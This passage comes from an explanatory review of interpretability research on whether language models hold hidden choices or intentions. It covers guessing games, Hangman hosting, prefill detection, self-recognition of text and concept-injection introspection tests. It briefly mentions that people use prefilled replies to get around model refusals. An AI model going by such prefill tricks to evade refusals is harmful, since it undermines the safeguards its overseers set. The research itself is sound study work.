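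$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(\text{yes} \mid \text{"Is it } i\text{?"}) = 1$$

Huang and colleagues asked each question 200 times with $n = 10$. For 11 of the 17 models, the "yes" rates summed to less than 0.05, so those models almost always answered "no". The sum was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.20 for Llama 3.1 405B. Only Llama 3.1 8B (0.98) and one version of GPT-4o (1.09) came within 0.1 of the target of 1.

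A model that keeps its choice must have a sum of 1, but so would a model that picked a new number at random for every question. The GPT-4o version answered "yes" to 7 in 60.5% of trials, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%, so it favoured 7 but didn't choose it consistently. Its sum also depended heavily on the range, falling from 2.18 for three numbers to 1.6 for five and 0.08 for twenty. The value near 1 for ten numbers was therefore probably a coincidence.

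The models whose sums were near zero may still have leaned toward a particular number. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models answer by how likely a guess is to be right, and since a guess at one number in ten is usually wrong, they usually say "no". A model could do this and still name 7 every time if the user asked for the number outright. Asking both ways would help show whether a model has made no choice or has made one that yes/no questions fail to reveal.

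In a longer game, Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o up to 250 comparison questions about an object it had supposedly chosen, such as whether it was heavier than a cat. GPT-4o finished without contradicting itself in 13.5% of 200 trials. They attribute the contradictions mainly to the lack of a stored object. But GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 72.5% of trials when the prompt named the object at every step and listed the correct order of all the objects by properties such as size and weight, so most of the failures probably have other causes, such as mistakes in comparing two objects.

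### Drifting answers

Some experimenters ask the model for its choice at several points in the game. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models ten options and asked after every turn which one they had selected. They asked in a separate copy of the conversation, which kept the questions out of the main game. Most models ran at temperature 0, which ruled out random draws. GPT-4o changed its answer at 43% of turns when the options were numbers and at 23% when they were things such as animals, and it changed at least once in every game. Luo and colleagues interpret these changes as drift in a hidden goal.

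Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that there was no choice to drift. He gave Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options and told them: "Secretly choose one of them. Do not reveal it. Respond only with DONE." The software supplied "DONE" itself, so every run had the same text and the same internal state. He then measured the probability of each answer before any sampling:

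| What the conversation contained | Later answers |
|---|---|
| Only the instruction to choose secretly | Spread over the ten options |
| A statement that the secret choice was number 8 | About 99.9% of the probability on 8 |
| A choice that the model had sampled earlier | Matched that choice in about 99% of cases |

When the models were only told to choose secretly, their answers to repeated questions changed, as Luo and colleagues also found. The changes almost disappeared when the choice was stated, so both models can keep a choice and report it over several turns once it is in the text. The instruction to choose secretly did not produce a strong leaning, which matches the first outcome, where the model forms no choice. Some of the changes may also be reasonable, because the software's yes/no answers during the game narrowed the options down to number 8, and a model without a choice should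 revise its answer as they come in.

Ordinary training gives a model little reason to settle on an option silently. If a character in a story thinks of a number and reveals it a page later, a model that had settled on 4 would make a large error whenever the number turned out to be 7. Spreading the probability over the numbers people tend to pick gives a lower average error. Luo and colleagues tried to counter this by penalising a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for moving away from the answer probabilities it gave when first asked. The model then changed its answer at 14% of turns instead of 37%, though it still changed at least once in 95% of games. These results don't show whether the model had learned to store a choice or to recompute a steadier preference.

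### Hangman and a written private memory

In Hangman, the host picks a secret word and shows where each correctly guessed letter occurs. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model which sees only the public conversation cannot host the game properly. Suppose the visible pattern fits both "cat" and "car", and the player guesses T. The host must reveal a T if the secret is "cat" and say there is none if it is "car". The conversation so far is the same in both cases, so the model is equally likely to reveal a T whichever word is the secret, and it cannot be right every time.

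The proof assumes that either word could be the secret after the same conversation, so it rules out a secret drawn at random without leaving a token in the text, but not a preference fixed by the opening request. A model that always picked "cat" after that request could answer every guess correctly, and a player who didn't know about the preference could not tell "cat" from "car" until T or R came up. Experiments are needed to determine whether real models have such a preference.

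Baldelli and colleagues tested four open-weight reasoning models with 50 games per condition. After four turns, they split each game into separate copies. In one, they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word, testing five words that fitted the letters so far, including the revealed one. The model passed if it said "yes" only to the revealed word and had not already given that word away.

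| What the model could read | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public conversation only | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| Public conversation and the best of four existing memory systems | 6% | 14% | 6% | 8% |
| All its earlier reasoning | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| A private note that it rewrote every turn | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |

The existing memory systems store and retrieve what the conversation has made public, so they had no secret word to retrieve. The private note worked because the model wrote the word down and the software put the note back into its prompt at each turn. The note usually took up fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth of the space that all the earlier reasoning needed. When the model decided when to update the note, Qwen3 32B passed 12% of games and the other models passed 50% to 78%. A note also doesn't stop a model from revealing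 its secret. In a second task, the model played a patient with a hidden illness, and Qwen3 32B passed 18% of games with a note, partly because it tended to name the illness.

These results strongly support using a written private memory in applications that depend on a fixed secret, such as practice interviews for medical students. They are less informative about the cache. With a note, the model reads a word from the text, just as it did when Shkolnikov stated the choice. Without one, the low scores do not distinguish between the first two outcomes, because a model can fail either because it formed no choice or because the yes/no questions did not bring out the choice it formed. The 20-billion-parameter model usually rejected all five words, while the 120-billion-parameter model often accepted several.

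### When the choice is in the reasoning

A reasoning model can choose a different word in each run, because the program samples the word while the model reasons, and the word becomes part of the text. The model can read that word in a later turn only if the service keeps the reasoning. The public-only condition of the Hangman test removed the same reasoning models' reasoning after each turn, and their scores fell from at least 82% to at most 12%. Baldelli and colleagues saw the same failure in commercial chatbots running GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

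Shanahan and colleagues had already pointed out that a hidden monologue would solve the problem, as would an encoded note in the visible conversation.

Written reasoning can make a model appear to have remembered a choice that it made only at the end. In another test by Huang and colleagues, the user asks the model to think of four numbers and then gives a series of instructions for copying, moving and removing them. The instructions come from a magic trick in which the last number left always equals one set aside earlier, whatever the starting numbers. Without written reasoning, the models named matching numbers in at most 26% of trials. With it, DeepSeek-R1 did so in all 150 trials and OpenAI's o3-mini in 97%. But because the trick works for any four numbers, a model can invent them when the final question arrives and run through all the steps in its reasoning, so it can succeed without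 having had any numbers in mind earlier.

### Looking for the choice in the activations

Probing a model's internal vectors can show when a choice forms. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) gave models two documents that contradicted each other and trained probes to detect which one the model would follow. In a Qwen model, a probe on layer 13 scored 0.994 while the model was forming its answer, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe still identified the document the model followed when the researchers swapped the order of the two. Probes on the end of the prompt were much weaker. In this task, at least, the choice seems to become clear only as the model answers, which is too late for the kind of choice the guessing games require.

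Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) looked for a silent choice directly. The researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. They read its internal vectors with a method called the Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes in detail. For each layer $l$, the method averages how a small change in the residual vector $h_l$ at position $t$ affects the final-layer vectors at that position and later ones:

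$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{l,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

The average covers 1,000 ordinary texts. Multiplying $h_l$ by $J_l$ and converting the result into vocabulary scores gives a list of words that the vector tends to make the model write, immediately or later. The lens needs no training labels, which suits a hidden choice because the experimenter doesn't know the right answer in advance. It finds only concepts that correspond to a single token.

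Just before Claude answered "soccer", "Soccer" was at the top of the list. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "Soccer" with an equally strong one for "Rugby", Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. This is good evidence that the answer depended on the pattern. But the researchers read and edited the pattern right before the answer, so Claude may not have chosen a sport until it had to name one.

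Another Anthropic experiment comes closer to holding something in mind. The researchers asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying out an unrelated sentence about a painting. As it copied, the lens showed "nine" and, in higher layers, "seven", although neither number appeared in the output. Claude can therefore compute an unwritten result while writing about something else. However, the prompt determined that result, whereas a model asked to think of any sport has to choose one itself.

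The lens or a similar method also needs to be checked on a model known to have a secret. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) used 21 versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about a particular word without writing it. The researchers compared each version's internal vectors at the start of its replies with those of the original model on the same conversations. In 17 of the 21 versions, the secret word was among the top four candidates for at least one group of vectors that appeared only after training. Training had put the word in the weights, so the model could retrieve it at every token without storing a choice in the cache. The result shows that internal vectors can reveal a secret, which makes a failure to find one in an ordinary guessing game more informative.

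The sport experiment could test whether Claude keeps an unspoken choice if the researchers applied the lens when Claude says it has thought of a sport, several turns before it has to name one. If "Soccer" already stood out there, they could swap it for "Rugby" at that position only and see whether the later answer changed.

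## Testing whether a model knows which words it meant to say

When an experimenter asks Claude to think of a sport, nobody knows in advance whether it has chosen one. With a prefill, the experimenter puts the word in the model's turn, so they know the model didn't choose it. If the model can distinguish such a word from one it was about to say, it may be using something it computed before the word appeared.

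### The forced word

Lindsey built a test of this kind in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. It has three steps:

1. The user shows the model a sentence, such as "The train left ten minutes late", and asks which word comes to mind.
2. The experimenter fills in the model's reply with a randomly chosen word, such as "bread".
3. The user asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident.

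Claude models typically call the prefilled word "bread" an accident. They are right, but this is weak evidence that they remember anything, because anyone reading the conversation can see that bread has nothing to do with a late train. Lindsey also notes that Anthropic's training makes Claude fairly good at noticing out-of-character replies, since people use prefills to get around refusals.

A model could reach the right answer in two ways. Just before "bread", it computed a prediction for its reply, perhaps "delay", and the keys and values at that position may hold a trace of this prediction. When the user asks about the word, a later token could read the trace and find that it doesn't match "bread". Alternatively, the model could recompute from the sentence how likely it would have been to say "bread", without using the old prediction. Lindsey describes these as two ends of a spectrum,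 because the entries the model reads can range from low-layer ones, which mostly reflect the words, to high-layer ones, which reflect a nearly finished prediction.

The experimenter can tell the two strategies apart by making the model represent "bread" while it reads the sentence, without changing the text. But this edit might merely make the model more willing to approve of anything to do with bread. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

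| What the experimenter adds | The model reads its stored prediction | The model judges the fit from the words alone | The added concept makes the model approve of "bread" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Accident | Accident | Accident |
| "Bread", before the forced word | Intended more often | Accident | Intended more often |
| An unrelated concept, before the forced word | Accident | Accident | Accident |
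| "Bread", after the forced word | Accident | Accident | Intended more often |

### What happened in Claude

Lindsey represented a concept by recording the residual vector just before Claude's reply to a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average vector for 100 other words. Lindsey then added this difference to the residual stream at the tokens of the sentence, in one layer at a time. This changed the keys and values at those tokens in the layers above, so later tokens read altered entries. The software runs the model over the whole conversation and adds the vector when it reaches the sentence. The paper calls this injection retroactive, but it doesn't alter a finished computation.

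The test used 50 random pairs of a sentence and a forced word. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged how often Claude disavowed the word, which Lindsey calls the apology rate. A reply did not count as an apology if Claude first claimed the word and then backed away.

In Claude Opus 4.1, injecting the matching concept before the forced word significantly reduced the apology rate across a range of layers. Injecting it afterwards, on the tokens of the user's question, did not have a similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended on what it represented before the word appeared, so a general bias in favor of bread doesn't explain the result.

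Injecting the vector had the strongest effect slightly past the middle of the model. Injecting it about two-thirds of the way up was ineffective, though that depth worked best in Lindsey's tests of whether a model notices an injected concept. A vector added there cannot change the keys and values in lower layers, so the model's check of whether it meant a word probably relies on cache entries between the two depths. Lindsey concludes that Claude uses different mechanisms for the two tasks.

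Lindsey compared Claude versions from the Claude 3 family to Opus 4.1. For each one, he took the largest fall in the apology rate across all layers and injection strengths, measured against the lower of two control rates, one with no injection and one with an unrelated concept injected. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest falls, and many of the others showed some fall. But picking the best setting for each model biases the results upward. With 50 trials, an apology rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the best of many settings will often beat the controls by chance. The small effects in the weaker models are therefore doubtful, while the effect in Opus 4.1 is harder to dismiss because it appeared across a range of layers. It is unclear why Opus 4 and 4.1 did better, since Claude versions differ in size, training data and much else.

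### What the injection could have changed

The result rules out a model that works only from the words, but it leaves two explanations. The position just before the reply attends to the sentence, so the injected concept could have shifted the prediction there from "delay" to "bread". In that case, when the user later asked, the model would have retrieved a stored prediction that matched the forced word. Alternatively, the model could have ignored that prediction and used the sentence's middle-layer cache entries to judge afresh whether the word fitted. Those entries now contained "bread" too, so the word would have fitted well.

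Lindsey tried to rule out a cruder version of the second explanation, in which the injection overwrites the sentence and the model processes a text about bread instead. To do this, the experiment also measured whether the model could copy the sentence correctly. In a separate test with the same prompt format, Opus 4.1 could both copy the sentence and name the injected word at moderate injection strengths, which suggests that an injected concept can coexist with the text. A finer test would add the concept only at the last position before the forced word, where the model forms its prediction. Blocking attention from the user's question back to that position would also show whether the model needs what is stored there.

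Lindsey suggests that attention heads might check whether the word in the reply agrees with the word the model had been about to say. The query would represent the first word and the key the second. Training could favour such heads because knowing whether the last word was surprising helps predict what comes next.

The experiments used only one or a few wordings of the prompt, and Lindsey expects the results to depend on the wording. This seems likely, because *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* found that open-weight models were highly sensitive to the prompt in a related test, detecting injected concepts.

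### Swapping the question in an open-weight model

In the closest test on an open-weight model, G. and Lindsey (2026) edited the cache of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct directly. Their paper, *From Simulation to Enaction*, used pairs of requests of equal length. One request left the topic open, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and the other named it, such as "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting".

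The first test was whether the model leans toward a topic before it writes anything. In 50 random samples for each of eight open-ended requests, the chat model kept returning to a few topics, while the base model, which had no chat training, spread its answers more widely. This preference for certain topics is the weak kind of choice that a fixed prompt allows.

G. and Lindsey then told the model that there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the start of its reply. The model had to answer the request, analyse its answer and judge whether the start had been prefilled. When they prefilled "Haggis is" after the open request about food, the model usually reported a prefill. In five of the eight topics, it detected prefills of 4 to 15 tokens with a probability between 0.56 and 0.99.

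Next, they replaced the keys and values at the user's tokens with those from the request that named haggis. The probability of reporting a prefill fell below 0.01 in four of the five topics and to 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements. The reverse swap made the model wrongly report a prefill when it had freely chosen a food, though it correctly reported none without the swap. This happened in all eight topics for at least one starting point of the swap, and in five when the swap began at the first generated token.

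The swap worked even when it came after the answer, just before the model began its analysis, so the model had not settled the verdict while writing. It seems to compare the answer with the user's tokens only when it has to judge.

G. and Lindsey interpret the swapped entries as a stored intention, but those entries also carry the words of the question. After the swap, the model processes later tokens as if the request were "Describe haggis". A model that judged from scratch whether an answer fit that request would accept haggis and reject pizza, giving the same verdicts whether or not it had ever intended anything. Lindsey's earlier test on Claude is stronger in this respect because it left the words in place. A better version of the swap would copy only the entries for "and explain why you find it interesting", which is the same in both requests, much as Brauer and colleagues copied only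 the entries at the dots.

The experiment does rule out one simple shortcut. A model could mark each unexpected word as it reads it and later look for the marks. The surprise of a word is

$$S = -\ln p$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave the word. In the earlier example, "dog" at 40% has a surprise of 0.9 and "lizard" at 0.5% has a surprise of 5.3. G. and Lindsey found directions in the residual stream that track this quantity. They computed how the swap changed the output of attention, then added back only the part of the change that lay along directions for surprise and for the model's uncertainty. The verdict stayed as it was without the swap. Adding back everything else reproduced the full effect, so in this model the verdict does not seem to rest on a stored sense of surprise.

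### How often models notice a prefill

The tests so far used words or topics chosen to clash with the request. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, used less obvious insertions and counted how often eight models noticed. They wrote 1,527 harmless either/or questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. For each model, they kept the questions it answered the same way across seven rewordings, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. They then inserted text arguing for the other option, either as the model's reasoning, as the first words of its reply or as a complete earlier turn, and asked the model whether it had written all of its earlier text.

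Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on the kind, and never disowned an unaltered reply. Wang and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on altered and unaltered text, so guessing scores 50%. Opus 4.5's best result, 35% on altered text and 100% on unaltered text, gives about 68%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and three open-weight models, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3, detected almost none of the insertions.

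These figures depend heavily on how the experimenter asks. In a separate comparison, Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy on inserted reasoning rose from 72% to 96% when it could reason before answering. So a low score on a blunt question does not show that a model lacks the ability. The Llama model in the haggis test had a detailed warning, a list of signs to look for and room to analyse, which may partly explain why it did much better than the other open-weight models.

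To find out what the models react to, Wang and colleagues had other models rephrase the inserted text without changing its argument. They also compared text arguing against a model's preference with text arguing for it. The table shows how much each change multiplied the odds of a response. For example, multiplying the odds by 4.7 turns a 10% chance into a 34% chance.

| Model | Disowns the text: rephrased by another model | Disowns the text: argues against its preference | Ends up rejecting the text's position: argues against its preference |
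|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | × 4.7 | × 1.7 | × 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | × 5.7 | × 1.8 | × 16.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | × 22.7 | × 1.7 (not significant) | × 6.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | × 1.0 | × 3.7 | × 13.5 |

The Claude models reacted mostly to style, while Gemini 3 Flash reacted to the opinion. The high scores in the last column are weak evidence of recognition, because a model that ignored the inserted text and gave its usual answer would also reject the text whenever it argued for the other option and agree with it otherwise. Opus 4.5 did go back to its usual answer without disowning the text in 28% of trials with an invented earlier turn and 25% of trials with invented reasoning.

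Longer transcripts contain even more cues about who wrote them. Opus 4.5 distinguished its own work from other models' well on software repair transcripts, but was close to chance on ordinary chats. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were more likely to claim a repair as their own if it had succeeded, but Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful repairs. The testing software had also left hidden formatting tags in GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags as a clue, and removing them changed how often models disowned the text.

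All of these cues are in the text, so a model could use them without access to any earlier internal state. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests measure behaviour and don't identify the mechanism. Detection rates alone therefore cannot show whether a model remembers what it was about to say.

### Invented reasons

When Lindsey injected the matching concept and Claude accepted the forced word, Claude also explained why the word had come to mind. In one of the two published examples, the explanation was plausible and Claude stood by it. In the "bread" example, the explanation was so odd that Claude backed away from it. Both explanations of where the word came from must be false, since the experimenter had supplied it.

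In such a reply, the model's claim that it meant the word depends on an internal state, because injecting the concept makes the claim more common. There is no such evidence for the surrounding story, and the model probably makes it up to fit the claim. Someone who read only the story could mistake it for a detailed memory of a choice.

A model can also give a doubtful reason for a correct verdict. In a transcript that G. and Lindsey published, Llama correctly identified an answer about a colour as prefilled and explained that the opening was more poetic than its usual tone. The instructions had told it to look for changes of style, so it may have repeated that suggestion. The swap experiments instead point to a mismatch between the request and the topic as the cause of its verdict.

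Wang and colleagues sorted the reasons Opus 4.5 gave in 2,322 cases where it had detected an insertion. When the insertion was fake reasoning, Opus 4.5 mentioned odd structure in 97% of its explanations, mainly a visible tag that marks the start of reasoning. When the insertion was the opening of a reply, it mentioned a voice unlike Claude's own in 77%. These explanations are also only the model's own accounts, but the rephrasing test shows separately that style affects Claude's verdicts, so the ones about voice are probably at least partly accurate.

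### Recognising one's own text in a new conversation

If a user copies a model's old answer into a new conversation, the model can no longer read what it computed while writing that answer. It builds a new cache from the pasted text, usually without the request that led to the answer. It can then judge whether it wrote the text only by how probable it finds the words and whether the style resembles its own.

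Early studies disagreed about whether models can recognize their own text. According to Lindsey's summary, Panickssery and colleagues found that models have some ability to distinguish their own text from that of other models or people, and that extra training makes them very good at it. Davidson and colleagues used different prompts and found that models did not consistently recognize their own text, because they picked the answer that seemed best, whoever had written it.

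In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tried to settle the disagreement by testing ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, then judged the texts from all ten models. When asked whether they had written a given text, the models were right on average 82.1% of the time for short texts and 72.3% for long ones. Always answering "no" would have scored 90%, since nine in ten texts came from another model. When the models had to pick the writer from a list of the ten, they were right about 10% to 11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

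GPT and Claude models wrote 40% of the texts but received 94.0% of the guesses for short texts and 97.7% for long ones. GPT-4.1 always named itself. In one explanation, GPT-5 ruled itself out, claiming that GPT-5 had not been released yet. Bai and colleagues found that the models tended to associate good writing with the GPT and Claude families, similar to what Davidson and colleagues saw. A model can therefore fail this test because of its assumptions about AI companies, even if it has useful information about the text.

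There is evidence that models do have such information. G. and Lindsey had five chat models read answers to the same 20 questions, written by themselves and by the other four. At each word they measured the entropy of the model's next-word prediction:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p_v \ln p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability of vocabulary entry $v$. Entropy is zero when the model puts all the probability on one word and grows as it spreads the probability over more words. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on answers from other sources. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 at about 70 billion. The base version of Llama, without chat training, didn't show it.

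So a large chat model reacts differently to its own text, even when it cannot say that the text is its own. This may also explain a disagreement that G. and Lindsey describe. Wataoka and colleagues found that models favour their own text largely because they find its words likely, but Ackerman and Panickssery found that the likelihood of the words was a poor predictor of what Llama-3-8B-Instruct said about authorship. G. and Lindsey suggest that a model's confidence and what it says about authorship depend on separate mechanisms, as their swap experiment indicated.

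### Intending a word and writing it

Another author's text would lower a model's entropy as much as its own text does if the model found both equally natural, so lower entropy on its own text is not a record of having written it. The forced-word test can't show who wrote the word that appeared either. The cache in that test still holds what the model computed before the word, which can show which words the model favoured, but identical text leaves identical caches whoever wrote it.

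A model that relies on its stored prediction will therefore deny that it meant to say "lizard" if it sampled that word by an unlikely draw, and it will say that it meant a prefilled "dog" if it had predicted "dog". When Claude accepted "bread" after an injection, its mistake was similar to the one with "dog". The injection probably made Claude more likely to say "bread", so "I meant to say that" reasonably described its altered state, although Claude had not written the word.

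The results of Wang and colleagues are consistent with this. Their basic insertions were texts the tested model had written earlier, when instructed to argue for a given side. They still counted "foreign" as the right answer, because the model hadn't written the text in that conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 identified these texts as foreign less often when they argued for the option it preferred.

Whether these count as mistakes depends on the question. Lindsey asked about intention. A person who makes a slip of the tongue says a word without intending it, so a model that disowns an unlikely "lizard" it sampled could be right. Wang and colleagues asked who generated the text, so the same answer would be wrong there. To separate intention from authorship, an experimenter could mix forced words with unlikely words that the model sampled itself, and ask both questions about each.

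## Testing whether a model can report a state planted in its cache

In the forced-word test, the experimenter doesn't know what the model had been about to say. If the experimenter instead plants a concept in the model's internal vectors, they know what is there and can ask the model whether it notices anything and, if so, what.

Lindsey ran a test of this kind in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The user told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so in half of the trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On injection trials, Lindsey added the vector for one of 50 words, such as "bread", to the residual stream at one layer. A trial counted as a success only if the model claimed to detect a thought before it named the right word.

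Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. Lindsey also ran 100 trials without an injection, and none of the production models claimed to detect anything. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would still have no false alarms in 100 trials about one time in 20, so the real rate could be slightly above zero, but it is well below 20%.

This success rate is weak evidence about whether the model used its cache, however, because the injection began just before the question and continued to the end of the answer. As the model chose each word, the layers above the injection could read the vector at the current position without attending to any earlier one. A test of the cache has to stop the injection before the model starts to answer.

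### Injecting only into the first turn

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, did this with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has 64 layers. They made steering vectors for nine concepts: cats, bread, love, fear, death, truth, creativity, programming and music. Each trial has four steps:

1. The model processes a first message, which explains the experiment, and a fixed reply that contains only a pair of braces. Meanwhile, the software adds the vector in layers 21 to 42.
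2. The software keeps the resulting cache and removes the vector.
3. A second message asks "Do you detect an injected thought in your previous message?" and the software starts the reply with "The answer is".
4. The experimenters record the probability that the next word is "yes".

The text is the same with and without the injection, and the model writes nothing while the vector is active, so its own words cannot reveal the concept. The runs differ only in the first turn's keys and values above layer 20. If the probability of "yes" changes, attention at later tokens must have read those entries.

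With this prompt, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added a document to the first message that explained how a model could read its earlier states through the cache. It summarised Janus's argument about the many paths through a transformer and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With the document, the probability of "yes", averaged over the nine concepts, was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. The planted state had a large effect on a later answer, although "no" was still more likely on average.

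The effect depended on the concept and on what the prompt said about the injection. Pearson-Vogel, writing as vgel, first described the experiment in the blog post *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*. In that post, injecting "cat" with the document raised "yes" to 53%, and injecting "bread" raised it to 20%. When the prompt wrongly stated that the concept was only between the braces, injecting "cat" raised "yes" to just 22%.

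### What the later position picked up

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tested whether the cache reveals which concept they had injected. They showed the model a numbered list of the nine concepts plus "no injection" and asked for the right number. They shuffled the list between trials, so a vector that merely made the word "love" more likely would not produce the correct digit. They scored the results by mutual information, which measures how much the model's choice reveals about the injected concept:

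$$I = \sum_{i,j} P(i,j)\,\log_2\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

Here $P(i,j)$ is the probability that the researchers injected concept $i$ and the model picked concept $j$. The result is 0 if the two are unrelated and $\log_2 9 = 3.17$ bits if the model's choice always identifies the concept.

The best of 24 prompts gave 1.66 bits of information, about as much as narrowing nine options down to three. When the prompt asked directly about injected thoughts, the explanatory document raised the figure from 0.61 to 1.05 bits.

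Accuracy varied widely between concepts. With the direct question and the document, the model picked "programming" in 99.7% of the cases where that was the injected concept, but also in 43% of all cases. It picked "love" in 39% of the cases where that was correct, compared with 5% of all cases. It almost never identified cats or bread, although "cat" had produced a strong "yes" in the blog post. Accuracy on "death" was 6% with this prompt and 89% with the best one.

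The researchers read these choices at layer 62 with the logit lens, the conversion into vocabulary scores that Geva and colleagues used, so they were not the model's actual answers. With the same method, the probability of "yes" began to respond to the injection around layer 48. The gap between runs with and without an injection was largest around layer 60, where "yes" came close to 100% in injected runs, and the gap shrank sharply in the last two or three layers. A model can therefore answer "no" after its intermediate layers have moved towards "yes". But a high reading in those layers does not prove detection, because in the blog post's version "yes" also rose there without any injection, though less.

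### The effect of the prompt

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues combined four ways of describing the intervention with six document options, one of which was no document. They scored each prompt by balanced accuracy. The table shows some of the results, including some for two larger models.

| Model | What the question asks about | Document | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | An injected thought | None | 50.1% |
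| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | An injected thought | Explains access to earlier states | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Fine-tuning towards a concept | Explains access to earlier states | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Whether a concept seems salient | None | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Whether a concept seems salient | Meaningless filler | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | An injected thought | Explains access to earlier states | 88.6% |
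| Llama 3.3 70B | An injected thought | None | 75.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | An injected thought | Explains access to earlier states | 37.9% |

The smaller Qwen model did best with a vague question, "Does some concept seem particularly salient to you right now?", and filler text that contained no information about how the model works. A model could answer this question correctly without detecting any interference. If the cached entries make the first turn look as if it were about cats, then cats are salient, just as they would be after a text about cats. The filler may help by giving the software more positions at which to add the vector, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the same filler did little to improve answers to the direct question.

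The fine-tuning result also weakens the case that the model recognises what happened to it. When the prompt falsely said that the researchers might have changed the model's weights, the model agreed more readily than it did to the true description.

The document had the opposite effect on Llama, making it answer "yes" 97% of the time when there was no injection. A balanced accuracy of 37.9% implies that it answered "yes" about 73% of the time when there was one, so the injection made "yes" less likely. The 39.9% figure therefore applies only to one model with one kind of prompt.

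In a small experiment, the researchers planted a state without adding a vector. They built the first turn's cache with a version of the Qwen model further trained on insecure code, then continued the conversation with the original model. The probability of "yes" rose by only 0.8 percentage points on average for the question about injection, but by 11.9 points for debatable questions such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. A vector added across 22 layers is a much stronger and more artificial signal than the trace of a runner-up such as "puppy", so a model's success in reporting such vectors does not show that it could report the runner-up.

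### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Many models seem better at noticing an injection than at naming it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald repeated Lindsey's test with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injection when there was none. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen reported injections in 53.9% of its coherent answers but named the right concept in only 13.9%.

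When Qwen guessed wrong, it named "apple" 74.8% of the time. The model also gives "apple" a probability of 97% when prompted to "Name a word" without any injection, so the guess probably reflects a default rather than the planted concept. If the model had partial information about the planted concept, its wrong guesses should resemble that concept.

In one variant, Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the user's question. Detection barely changed, which means the model could detect the injection at the answer's first token through the cache alone. This is weaker evidence than the first-turn design, because the vector was still active while the model read the question. When the injection had been in layer 50 or higher, the model named the concept much less often, which suggests that many of the correct names at those layers in the original test came from the vector acting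 on the answer as the model wrote it. Correct names tended to appear later in the answer than wrong ones, after 15 to 43 words compared with about 12.

These results need not conflict with the 1.66 bits that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues recovered, because that figure comes from checking the model's intermediate layers for a match with a short list, whereas the test here requires the model to name a concept without a list. Information can be present and readable in those layers without reaching a free answer. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the list result shows only that the effects of the injection persist, not that the model recognises them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this.

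Training can narrow the gap. In their summary of related work, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues describe a study by Rivera and Africa, who trained models to detect injected concepts. The best model detected 95.5% of concepts absent from its training and named 71.2%. This shows that models can learn to report such content, but it doesn't show that they do so without this training.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) is more sceptical. The models tested could not reliably tell tampering with their internal states from manipulated input, which suggests that they react to anything abnormal. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that changing the input also changes the internal states, so a model might detect the change but misjudge where it came from. That is a fair reply, but it also means that a "yes" doesn't show that the model knows someone altered its activations.

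### Rival explanations and their controls

Each of the following explanations could produce a "yes" without the model recognising a planted state.

| Rival explanation | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model finds the concept in its own words, or the vector acts on the answer directly | Fix the first reply and remove the vector before the question (Pearson-Vogel and colleagues) | The effect remains |
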